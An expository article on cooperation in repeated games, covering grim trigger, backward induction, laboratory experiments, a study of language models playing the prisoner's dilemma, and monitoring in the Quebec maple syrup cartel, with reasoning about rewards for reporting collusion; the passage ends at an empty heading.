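# Cooperation in repeated games with many players, and the reward for reporting that breaks it

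## Repeated play, patience and the decision to report

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, each knowing something about what the others did before. Such games are part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Players who would cheat one another in a single meeting can often cooperate if they expect to meet again, because anyone who cheats loses the gains from later meetings. Economists have applied this idea to firms that together keep prices high, farmers who share pastures and irrigation systems, and countries that sign environmental agreements. These examples come from the Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), an account of the work of that year's economics laureates, Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling.

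Cooperation of this kind is called collusion when it harms an outsider, such as a customer who pays the high price that firms have agreed on, or a user whose data the players hold. Outsiders can rarely watch colluders directly, but the colluders know what they are doing, so one remedy is a reporting reward, which the outsider pays to a member who comes forward with evidence. How much the outsider must pay depends on what the member gives up by reporting.

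### A single round

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied strategy at the RAND Corporation around 1950, while the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. If both confess, both go to prison, though with early parole. Theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". In the table, Row's payoff comes first in each cell and higher numbers are better.

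| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | −5, 10 |
| **Row defects** | 10, −5 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs 5, 10 and 0 come from a worked example in Rasmusen (2005), *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. Replacing the −5 with any other negative number would not change the argument.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 10 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do, and the same holds for Column. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 5 if both had cooperated.

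Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. In games with several moves, this definition allows equilibria that rest on empty threats. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022), a paper on paying database servers to report one another, illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. A Nash equilibrium can include the responder's threat to refuse anything but a fair share, even though refusing a small offer, once it is made, only loses the responder money. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires that no player gain by departing alone at any point in the game, whatever has happened before. Similarly, colluders' threat to punish a reporter deters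 reporting only if they would want to carry it out when the time came.

### The value of later rounds

Now let the two players repeat the game. The single round that they play again and again is the stage game, and a strategy becomes a rule for choosing each move in the light of everything that has happened so far. To compare strategies, a player has to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. The usual device is the discount factor, δ, a fraction between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a payoff of 1 one round from now. A payoff of 1 two rounds from now is worth δ², and so on. A payoff of 1 in every round from the next one on, for ever, is worth

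δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ).

To see why, call the sum X. Next round the player collects 1 and again has a stream worth X ahead, so X = δ(1 + X), which gives X = δ/(1−δ). The stream is worth 1 at δ = 0.5, 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. The sum climbs steeply as δ nears 1, so small differences in patience there produce large differences in the value of the future.

A low δ can reflect impatience or a chance that the relationship will end. If play continues after each round with probability 0.99, a player who does not mind waiting values a payoff of 1 per future round at 99, the expected number of rounds to come. John Nash made this point in comments on a draft of Flood's 1952 report, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When impatience and the risk of a break both matter, δ is the discount factor multiplied by the probability that play continues. A player with a discount factor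 of 0.99, in a game that continues with probability 0.9, should use a δ of 0.891, which makes the same payoffs worth only about 8.

Nash also described the simplest strategy that exploits all this. Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and never again afterwards. Suppose both players use it. A player who cooperates gets 5 now and 5 in every later round. A player who defects gets 10 now, and from then on the other player defects for ever, so that the best the cheat can get is 0 a round. Cooperation pays when

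5 + 5δ/(1−δ) ≥ 10 + 0, or 5δ/(1−δ) ≥ 5,

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. The left side of the shorter inequality is the stake, the present value of the future cooperation that a cheat loses. The right side is the extra profit from cheating once. At δ = 0.4 the stake is about 3.3 and cooperation collapses. At δ = 0.9 it is 45, and at δ = 0.99 it is 495, beside which a one-time gain of 5 is trivial. For other payoffs the critical δ is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff to a lone defector, R the payoff to mutual cooperation and P the payoff to mutual defection.

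Grim trigger also passes the test of subgame perfection. After a defection, both players defect for ever. A player who returned to cooperation alone would get −5 instead of 0, and the other player would keep defecting anyway, so neither wants to return and the threat is believable. It is also the harshest punishment available in this game, so if grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation, no other strategy can. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same critical value, 1/2. Below 1/2 the only equilibrium is defection in every round, and at exactly 1/2 many others appear at once.

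### A known last round

The analysis so far has assumed that another round might always follow. Suppose instead that both players know they will play exactly 20 rounds. In round 20 the stake is zero because no rounds remain, so the players face an ordinary single prisoner's dilemma and both defect, whatever has happened before. In round 19 they know that nothing they do will change this, so the stake is zero again and both defect. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

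This argument, called backward induction, leaves permanent defection as the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Rasmusen shows that players also always defect in every Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker concept. The result holds for any finite number of rounds and however patient the players are, even for a million rounds at δ = 0.99. There are exceptions, for instance when the stage game has more than one equilibrium, and people in experiments often cooperate until close to the end.

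Under indefinite repetition, backward induction cannot start because there is no known last round in which the stake is certain to be zero. If play continues after every round with the same probability, the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in round 1,000 as in round 1. An uncertain end date does not by itself rule out backward induction, however. Rasmusen distinguishes a game with a constant chance of ending from one that will end on some uncertain date before a known deadline. In the second, the time that can remain shrinks to nothing as the deadline approaches, so backward induction applies.

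Gregory Kavka turned this point into an objection in 1983, since every real relationship has some deadline. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot deal with the same customer more than about a trillion times. Kavka asked why, if both of them know that, they don't cheat at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reply is that a vague upper limit is not enough for backward induction. The two must work out the particular day on which the chance of meeting again becomes too small to deter cheating, and each must know that the other has worked out the same day. People who know only that they will die eventually cannot do this. The reply seems right, and it means that "no known last round" describes what the players know rather than how long they will actually keep playing.

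### What repetition permits

Cooperation under grim trigger is one instance of a much more general result, called the folk theorem because nobody is sure where it came from. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) proves the version closest to grim trigger. If players are patient enough, they can sustain indefinitely any outcome of the stage game that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of that game would. They keep to this outcome until someone deviates, then play that Nash equilibrium forever.

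Fudenberg and Maskin showed that harsher punishments can sustain a wider range of outcomes. Patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. This always holds with two players, but with three or more it requires a condition on the payoffs called "full dimensionality", which in effect ensures that the group can punish one member without hurting itself as much. Harsher punishments add nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is already the worst that one player can do to the other. They matter in games where players can do more damage than they would by withdrawing cooperation.

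The folk theorem is so general that it predicts almost nothing. Constant cooperation is an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and so are constant defection and nearly any mixture of the two. Rasmusen concludes that saying a particular behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game tells us nothing. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, also complain that "no action profile can typically be ruled out", and add that some equilibria work only if the players know the exact discount factor, δ. They therefore keep only equilibria whose strategies remain optimal at every sufficiently high δ. Grim trigger survives this test in a prisoner's dilemma where players see each other's moves, but when each player sees only a private, noisy signal, independent of what the others see, only defection in every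 round survives.

The 2005 Nobel Prize press release lists circumstances that make cooperation more difficult: many participants, infrequent meetings, a likely break in the relationship, a short horizon, and actions that others cannot clearly observe. A likely break lowers δ, and a short horizon invites backward induction. The effect of group size is harder to explain, because the condition for grim trigger does not include the number of players. If larger groups cooperate less easily, the reason must lie in what each member earns, how often members meet, or what they can see and do when someone cheats.

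### Paying for reports

Now add an outsider who pays for reports. In each round the members collude and each of them gains something from it. Any member may then hand the outsider evidence. The reporter collects the reward and, where the outsider fines colluders, escapes the fine. In exchange the reporter loses future collusion, because the others refuse to collude with someone who has reported them. A member reports when

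reward + penalty avoided > stake.

The smallest reward that meets this condition is the reward threshold. Suppose collusion is worth 5 a round to each of two members and a report ends it for good. With no fines, the reward must exceed 5 at δ = 0.5, 45 at δ = 0.9 and 495 at δ = 0.99. To get a report from a member as patient as the last, an outsider must pay more than 99 rounds of profit at once. If the member can also cheat the other colluders in the round of the report, the profit from cheating adds to the reward, so a smaller reward is enough.

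The penalty encourages a colluder to report only to the extent that they expect to pay it if they stay silent. A colluder who is certain that nobody else will talk, and that the outsider will never find out alone, avoids nothing by reporting, however large the fine. One who puts the chance of exposure this round at one in ten will count a fine of 200 as 20. The same risk in later rounds makes future collusion less valuable, which also lowers the stake.

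The folk theorem doesn't determine whether members will trust each other, so a cautious outsider sets the reward high enough for the worst case, in which each member is confident the others will stay silent. The reward can be much smaller if members know which round is last, because in that round they have no future collusion to lose. Gong and colleagues find that fees and penalties alone can deter their servers from colluding when the number of rounds is known, but that a positive reward is needed when it is unknown.

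The stake depends on how the members divide the gains, how often they meet and who punishes a reporter. At δ = 0.99, if a cartel splits a fixed total of 10 a round equally, growing from two members to ten cuts each member's share from 5 to 1 and the stake from 495 to 99. If the gain is instead a secret worth 5 a round to everyone who learns it, the stake stays at 495 as the group grows.

Colluders who meet less often have a smaller stake because their future gains are further off. If two colluders meet only every tenth round, they discount the next meeting by δ¹⁰, about 0.904, and each has a stake of roughly 47 instead of 495. Adding members can have the same effect when an outsider picks a few of them at random for each task, because any two members then meet less often.

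Who punishes the reporter can matter even more. Suppose a member colludes each round with one partner, drawn at random from 100, and then reports one of them. Under private punishment, only the betrayed partner refuses to collude afterwards, so the reporter loses about one round in a hundred and the stake is 4.95. Under shared punishment, all 100 refuse, and the stake is 495 again. Doubling the number of partners would halve the stake under private punishment but leave it unchanged under shared punishment. Some groups can also take money from a reporter, for example by keeping a deposit, and the reward must then cover that loss as well as the stake.

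## A prisoner's dilemma with a known or an unknown last round

Backward induction predicts that two players who know which round is their last will defect from the start, whereas under indefinite repetition grim trigger can keep patient players cooperating. Economists can test this in a laboratory, where they control both the payoffs and the ending. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared games of a fixed, known length with games that ended at random but lasted equally long on average. The average lengths had to match because people might cooperate more in longer games for reasons unrelated to retaliation.

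### Fixed lengths and random endings

The players were 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played anonymously through computers for money. They had a new partner in each match, meaning each repeated prisoner's dilemma. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether play went on. The probability of continuing was 1/2 or 3/4, so the expected length of a match was two or four rounds. In the other half, matches lasted exactly two or four rounds, and everyone knew the length. All sessions also included matches of a single round. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated in each of the first four rounds, counting only the fourth to tenth matches, when players had some experience.

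| Type of match | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3 | | | |
| Exactly two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |
| Random end, two rounds expected | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Random end, four rounds expected | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |

In the fourth round, 34.6 percent of players cooperated if the match might continue and 10.6 percent if they knew it would not, which is about the rate in single-round matches. Players seem to have anticipated this. In the first round, when both kinds of match had the same expected length, 46.2 percent already cooperated in matches that might continue, compared with 34.6 percent in matches with a known last round.

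Dal Bó also ran a finer test of the theory, using two versions of the game. Both paid 100 points to a lone defector and 10 to the victim. The first paid each player 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, and the second paid 75 and 45. The critical δ is about 0.54 in the first version and 0.45 in the second, so with a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second. The small change in payoffs raised cooperation, as the theory predicts, although 19 percent is still far from general cooperation.

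The theory's predictions are less accurate when the number of rounds is fixed. It predicts that nobody will cooperate in a match of exactly four rounds, yet a third of the players cooperated in the first round. As players gained experience, cooperation over all rounds of these matches fell from 32 percent in the first match to 21 percent in the tenth, while in random-length matches with the same expected length it rose from 40 to 46 percent. Dal Bó suggests that people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where both sides rarely know in advance which meeting will be their last.

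Other experiments have not always found a gap in average cooperation. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) mention a public-good experiment in which random endings did not raise contributions overall, though contributions fell more sharply between the first and last rounds when the length was fixed. They also mention a prisoner's dilemma experiment with no difference in average cooperation, but its subjects played only one match and so had no chance to learn. The evidence that cooperation collapses near a known end is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is low throughout.

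### How cooperation unravels

Ten matches may be too few for people to learn to reason backwards, and earlier experiments disagreed about whether experience made them defect sooner or later. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed data from five such experiments, then had students at New York University play 20 or 30 matches of a known length, either four or eight rounds. In both versions of the game, mutual cooperation paid each player 51 and mutual defection paid each 39. A lone defector got 87 and the other player 5 in the "difficult" game, compared with 63 and 22 in the "easy" game.

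To compare these settings, they calculated how confident a player must be that the partner will use grim trigger before grim trigger does better than always defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 10, 0 and −5, played for 20 rounds without discounting, grim trigger earns 100 against a partner who also uses it and −5 against one who always defects. Always defecting earns 10 and 0. If p is the probability that the partner uses grim trigger, the two strategies do equally well when

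100p − 5(1−p) = 10p,

which gives p = 1/19, or about 5 percent. Over four rounds p would have to be 1/3. Economists call this number the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting; "break-even belief" is a plainer name. It falls as matches get longer because there is more to gain from cooperating, while a player who uses grim trigger can still be cheated only once.

| Game | Break-even belief | Cooperation in round 1, matches 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, matches 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, matches 16–30 |
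|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The games in the two middle rows have the same break-even belief but different lengths, four and eight rounds, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because reasoning back from a distant end is harder. If that were the main reason, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation than the four-round one.

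Cooperation in the last round nearly disappeared in all four settings, and in the easy eight-round game defection then spread to earlier rounds. Students gradually adopted what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the partner does, up to some chosen round, and then defects whatever the partner does. The best reply to such a partner is to defect one round before the partner plans to. In the matches where cooperation survived the first round, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten matches played.

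The older studies disagreed because two kinds of learning were happening at once. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they learn to follow a steady threshold strategy, they defect less in the early rounds, so average cooperation can rise even as the breakdown near the end moves to earlier rounds. A short experiment with long matches shows mostly the rise in cooperation.

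To see how cooperation would change with more play, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round game, some cooperation remained in the early rounds at the end but was still declining. In the other three settings, it soon fell below 10 percent. When they put simulated students from the easy eight-round game into the difficult one, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 matches. Play thus moves toward the outcome that backward induction predicts, and the payoffs determine whether it does so quickly or very slowly.

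### Why a known end need not destroy cooperation

Backward induction rests on several assumptions, and cooperation can return when any of them fails. One is that the stage game has a single equilibrium, so that earlier play cannot affect the last round. For example, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 10, 0 and −5 could have a third move, a joint project that pays each player 3 if both choose it and −1 if only one does. A single round then has an equilibrium in which both defect and another in which both join the project.

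Suppose two players know that they will play exactly 20 rounds. They agree to cooperate for 18 rounds and join the project in the last two, and if either deviates, both defect in all remaining rounds. From round 18 onward, a player who cooperates gets 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, while one who defects gets 10 + 0 + 0 = 10. A player who defects earlier loses even more. In the last two rounds, neither player wants to be the only one to leave the project. The punishment is believable because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. With discounting, the players must be fairly patient, since the plan works only if 3δ + 3δ² is at least 5, which requires a δ of about 0.88 or more.

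Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved a general version of this result in 1985. If every player prefers some equilibrium of the stage game to another, and the payoffs meet a condition similar to Fudenberg and Maskin's, a long enough game with a known end can sustain almost everything that the folk theorem allows. An outsider who expects colluders to talk in the final rounds should therefore ask what else they do together. In the example, the stake in round 18 is 6, whereas it would be zero in the plain prisoner's dilemma.

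Players may also doubt that their partner is purely calculating. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can explain cooperation under a known end. A small doubt may be enough, since over 20 rounds the break-even belief is a one-in-nineteen chance of facing a grim-trigger player, at which grim trigger does as well as always defecting. A calculating player can then profit by imitating a grim-trigger player, because the first defection would reveal the imitation and end the partner's cooperation. Two calculating players may therefore both cooperate until close to the end. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations to test how much such players matter, cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster.

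Another explanation, which Roy Radner proposed in the 1980s, is that players may be content with nearly the best payoff they could get. Against grim trigger over 20 rounds, the best reply is to cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 105, compared with 100 for cooperating throughout. That is a gain of 0.25 points per round, and over 1,000 rounds it would be only 0.005. Players who ignore gains this small have no reason to start the unravelling. This would also explain why the unravelling was so slow in the easy game, where a lone defector gained only 12 points in the round they defected.

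Backward induction requires that both players know the number of rounds, that each knows the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this condition is enough to make cooperation possible. The proof uses Nash equilibrium rather than subgame perfection, but it still supports the reply to Kavka's objection about the shopkeeper.

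### What predicts cooperation when the end is unknown

Under indefinite repetition, theory allows both cooperation and defection, so only evidence can show which people choose. For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. Cooperation was more common in games where grim trigger could sustain it. By the seventh match, 49 percent of players in those games cooperated in the first round, compared with 14 percent in the other games.

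Treatments varied widely around the average. Three had a continuation probability of 7/8, high enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium in each. In one, 86 percent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh match. In the other two, only 30 and 35 percent did. The critical δ depends on how much a defector gains but not on how much the victim loses, and the victim lost far more in the two less cooperative treatments.

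The break-even belief accounts for that loss. In the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 10, 0 and −5, it is (1−δ)/δ. At δ = 0.5, a player must be certain that the partner will use grim trigger to break even by cooperating. The probability needed falls to one half at δ = 2/3 and to 11 percent at δ = 0.9. Where the break-even belief was above one half, Dal Bó and Fréchette found cooperation hardly more common than in single-round games. Where it was below one half, cooperation increased as the belief fell, but a majority cooperated reliably only where the belief was very small.

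Patience therefore helps colluders in two ways, by raising the stake and by reducing the trust they need to start. By the same arithmetic, if defecting at δ = 0.9 includes reporting the partner to an outsider, who fines the partner 40, the break-even belief rises from 11 to 53 percent. The defector's own payoffs are unchanged, but colluding becomes a risk that many players would refuse.

Players' earlier matches also affect whether they cooperate, and some of what happens in those matches is luck. A player whose previous partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, who was usually a different person. A previous match of 15 rounds instead of 5 added about 6 points. Dal Bó saw a similar effect from the order of the sessions. At a continuation probability of 1/2, 38 percent cooperated if they had just played matches with a probability of 3/4,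 compared with 15 percent if they had just played single rounds.

Laboratory players who cooperate mostly use simple strategies and punish defectors much as the theory assumes. In 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette had estimates, most of the strategies were grim trigger, always defecting or tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move.

### Guessing when the end will come

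When a player in these experiments defects after several rounds of cooperation, it is hard to tell why. The player may have feared that the partner was about to defect. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, eliminated that possibility by replacing the partner with a computer program. They told the players that the program used grim trigger, and showed its next move on the screen before each choice.

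Players earned 75 each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the other player 15. These payoffs make the critical δ 1/2. The 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 matches, at six continuation probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7. The continuation probability was constant within each match, so a player who cared only about expected earnings should have cooperated throughout when it was above 1/2 and defected throughout when it was below.

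Two students and one online worker were perfectly consistent in all 48 of their decisions. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) revised the paper with a second pool of students and put the share of such players at 1 to 3 percent. Players did respond to the probability that the game would continue. In the first round, 10 percent of the students cooperated when that probability was 0.1, and 76 percent did when it was 0.7. But more than half of all players went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, which only loses money against a program that never forgives.

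In another departure from the theory, which looks more deliberate, many players cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the match, apparently guessing that the end was near. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing" and compare it to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin that has come up heads several times is due to come up tails. Some of it may be confusion, because some of the players who did it also went back to cooperating after defecting. Yet it became more common with practice, rising among the students from 10 percent of matches in the first half of the experiment to 14 percent in the second. Players who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to do it and less likely to make the other mistake. The gamble sometimes succeeded: 17 percent of the students earned at least as much as the theoretically best strategy would have earned them,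 without following it.

Players therefore don't treat a random end quite the same as no end. In the formula, the stake stays constant from round to round, but a colluder who feels that the relationship has lasted suspiciously long will think the stake is smaller, and might report for a reward below the calculated threshold.

### Five language models

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They varied the probability that the game would stop after each round from 0.01 to 0.5 and asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in the way the theory suggests as stopping became more likely, while the strategies of Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama did not change. The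 models also played one another in games of ten rounds. They all cooperated throughout when told that a game would last "at least" ten rounds. When told that it would last exactly ten, four of them still cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round of each of its games. The four models could have scored higher by defecting in the last round, which earns more whatever the other player does. They may not have been trying to maximise points, however, because the instructions only explained the scoring. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always.

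## Seven thousand maple syrup producers: monitoring in large groups

The critical δ for grim trigger does not depend on the number of players. The maple syrup producers of Quebec suggest that large groups can cooperate, though many people have thought they cannot. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes the producers' federation as a cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90 percent of Canadian production. The federation monitors each member's sales, and a producer who breaks the rules risks a search of the sugar shack, the loss of the syrup, fines, legal action and finally the loss of the farm. Members do not seem to worry that a violation would start a price war.

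### How the federation watches its members

The cartel is legal. In 1989, 84 percent of producers voted for a joint marketing plan, and production quotas followed in 2004. The federation's member handbook, PPAQ's *Guide des producteurs et productrices acéricoles* (2025), gives a membership of 13,500 people in 8,400 businesses. Mignet's report for Quebec's agriculture ministry, *La production acéricole au Bas-Saint-Laurent et en Gaspésie* (2026), gives 6,839 businesses for 2023, so 7,000 is about right for businesses. Each quota holder learns in February how much syrup the business may sell that year, and all bulk syrup must go through the federation's sales agency. Independent inspectors grade more than 300,000 barrels a year, and each grading report lists the barrels under a single producer's number.

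This system misses syrup that a producer sells on the side. RMAAQ's *Décision 12780* (2024), a ruling by the province's farm-marketing board, describes one such case. In February 2021, federation agents investigating an unauthorised buyer found a note of barrels next to a producer's surname. They searched the federation's registers, visited the producer's maple grove that June and found six full barrels, and the producer admitted having sold syrup to the buyer. The board ordered the producer to pay $20,421 for 21 barrels, and a court can make such an order enforceable. Bailiffs repeatedly failed to find the producer, and the ruling came three and a half years after the visit.

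Most cases are more routine. RMAAQ's *Décision 12874* (2025) concerns a dairy farm that had more taps in its trees than its quota covered. After two visits and a calculation based on the number of taps, the federation charged the farm $4,146 for 2022 and $800 for 2023. It told the board that it had handled more than 500 files on producers with extra taps in those two years. About half of these producers paid nothing because they showed that they had sold enough syrup directly to consumers, which needs no quota, and the other half paid the penalty. Explore Parts Unknown's *Canada's Maple Syrup Cartel Puts the Squeeze on Small Producers* describes a harsher case, in which a court ordered one small producer to hand over her whole harvest to the federation.

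These records confirm the individual monitoring, the site visits, the fines and the legal action, although neither ruling took away anyone's farm. In each case the federation pursued only one producer. It could also rely on the law, which a secret cartel cannot, so the example is better evidence of what a large group must know than of how it can punish without help.

### One signal for everybody

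Individual monitoring would be unnecessary if nobody ever made mistakes. Suppose each of N players earns the fraction of the group that cooperates, minus 0.5 if they cooperate themselves. Everyone earns 0.5 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. After each round the players see a single public signal, "yes" if everybody cooperated and "no" if anybody defected. They play grim trigger, cooperating until the first "no" and defecting in every round after it.

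A single defector turns the signal to "no", whether there are ten players or 7,000. Defecting saves the cost but lowers the fraction that cooperates, for a one-time gain of 0.5 − 1/N. The defector then loses 0.5 in every later round. Cooperation holds when δ is at least (0.5 − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N). The threshold is 0.44 for ten players and just under 0.5 for 7,000, so a δ of 0.5 is enough for a group of any size.

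Now suppose that each player who means to cooperate defects by accident 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two players still see a "yes" in 98 percent of rounds and a hundred players in 37 percent, but for 7,000 players the chance of a "yes" is about 3 in 10³¹. A deliberate defection changes the signal only if the other 6,999 all avoid mistakes. The defector therefore loses essentially nothing, so everyone defects.

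### How much a group can learn

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information available to a group by its channel capacity, C. C is the most that the public signal can reduce, on average, the group's uncertainty about what all its members did. It is at most one bit for a yes-or-no signal, but can be up to 7,000 bits for a signal with a separate yes-or-no entry for each of 7,000 players.

A player's choice affects the signal only through what that player actually ends up doing, so it can have little influence on the signal if the signal reveals little about that player. Because the players err independently, the amounts that the signal reveals about each of them add up to at most C. The average player's influence is therefore limited by C/N, which shrinks as the group grows unless the signal becomes richer.

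From this they prove that cooperation is impossible when (1−δ)N/C is large. In every Nash equilibrium, the average player then behaves almost as if there were no later rounds. This holds whether all the players see the signal or only some do.

They also prove a near-converse, using random audits that reveal each player's action to everyone with probability C/N in each round. If (1−δ)N(log N)/C is close to zero, these audits are enough for a folk theorem much like Friedman's. In the proof, the players review one another over long blocks of rounds, and each is rewarded or punished only for their own audited actions. The scheme breaks down for everybody if any one player has an extremely lucky or unlucky run of audits. This is more likely with more players and less likely with longer blocks, so larger groups need longer blocks, which adds the factor of log N.

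If firms see only the market price, or fishermen only the total catch, C stays below a fixed limit however many of them there are. If each player observes a different partner, or customers rate each seller separately, as on eBay, C grows in proportion to N, so the size of the group hardly affects cooperation. The Quebec federation is in the second situation because every barrel it grades belongs to a known producer.

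### Seven thousand players at a δ of 0.99

For N = 7,000 and δ = 0.99, (1−δ)N is 70. With a single yes-or-no signal, (1−δ)N/C is at least 70, which suggests that cooperation will fail. To bring the ratio down to 1, the group needs about 70 bits per round, or a hundredth of a bit per player. The result on random audits requires C to be well above 620 bits, which is 70 times the natural logarithm of 7,000 (about 8.9). The theorems don't settle whether cooperation is possible when C is between 70 and 620 bits.

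A simple example shows why 70 is the right order of magnitude. Suppose that collusion is worth 5 a round, that cheating brings an extra 5 once, and that the group expels any member it catches. At δ = 0.99 the stake is again 495, so a 1-in-99 chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. That takes about 71 inspections per round among 7,000 members. If members break the rules by accident 1 percent of the time, the group will also expel about seven loyal members every ten rounds, which barely lowers the value of belonging. The theorem requires more because it guarantees almost any outcome, with little waste, for every member.

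All these conditions describe what happens as groups become very large, without giving exact thresholds. The impossibility theorem does give an explicit limit on how much the average player can be made to give up, but the limit is loose. With 7,000 players, a yes-or-no signal, δ = 0.99 and an error rate of 10 percent, it exceeds the entire range of payoffs and so rules out nothing. It would fall to a tenth of that range only at around a million players.

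### Punishing everyone

A group could also count defections and punish all its members when there are too many, as a cartel does when it answers suspiciously low sales with a price war. Suppose the count is exact and loyal members defect by accident 10 percent of the time. If all 7,000 members are loyal, there will be about 700 defections per round, give or take 25. A group that punishes everyone whenever the count exceeds 700 will therefore do so in about half of all rounds, even when everyone is loyal. One deliberate defection raises the chance of punishment by only 1.6 percentage points.

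A workable punishment has to meet two conditions. The extra chance of punishment from defecting, multiplied by the loss the punishment causes, must outweigh the gain from defecting. The average loss from false alarms in each round can't exceed the range of payoffs in the game. If defecting gains a third of that range, the extra chance must be at least a third of the chance of a false alarm. The group can achieve this only by raising the threshold until false alarms are very rare. But then one defection barely raises the chance of punishment, so the punishment must be very large to deter anybody. Since the punishment consists of lost future payoffs, the players' patience limits its size. The table gives the results of this calculation for an error rate of 10 percent.

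| Members | Defections that trigger punishment | Smallest δ that can work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 127 | 0.997 |
| 7,000 | about 900 | within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1 |

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove more generally that whenever the players' future payoffs rise and fall together in fixed proportions, cooperation requires 1/(1−δ) to be exponentially large in N. Better monitoring does not help, because even with perfect information about the errors, the best collective punishment depends only on whether the count has passed the threshold. A lower error rate does help a great deal. If members err only 1 percent of the time, the same calculation allows a δ of about 0.991 for 7,000 members. A large group that rarely makes mistakes might therefore manage with collective punishment, although targeted punishment would still be far easier.

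This affects what an outsider must pay for reports. If collusion continues after a report and the members punish only a reporter whom they can identify, the reporter expects to lose the stake multiplied by the chance of being identified. With a stake of 495 and a one in ten chance, the expected loss is 49.5, so an outsider who keeps reporters' names secret can offer a smaller reward. Secrecy does not help if the report ends the collusion altogether, because the reporter then loses the full 495. Unlike the Quebec federation, a large secret cartel also faces the difficulty that the records it must keep to punish members individually are evidence that an outsider would pay for.

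### Why numbers were thought to defeat cooperation

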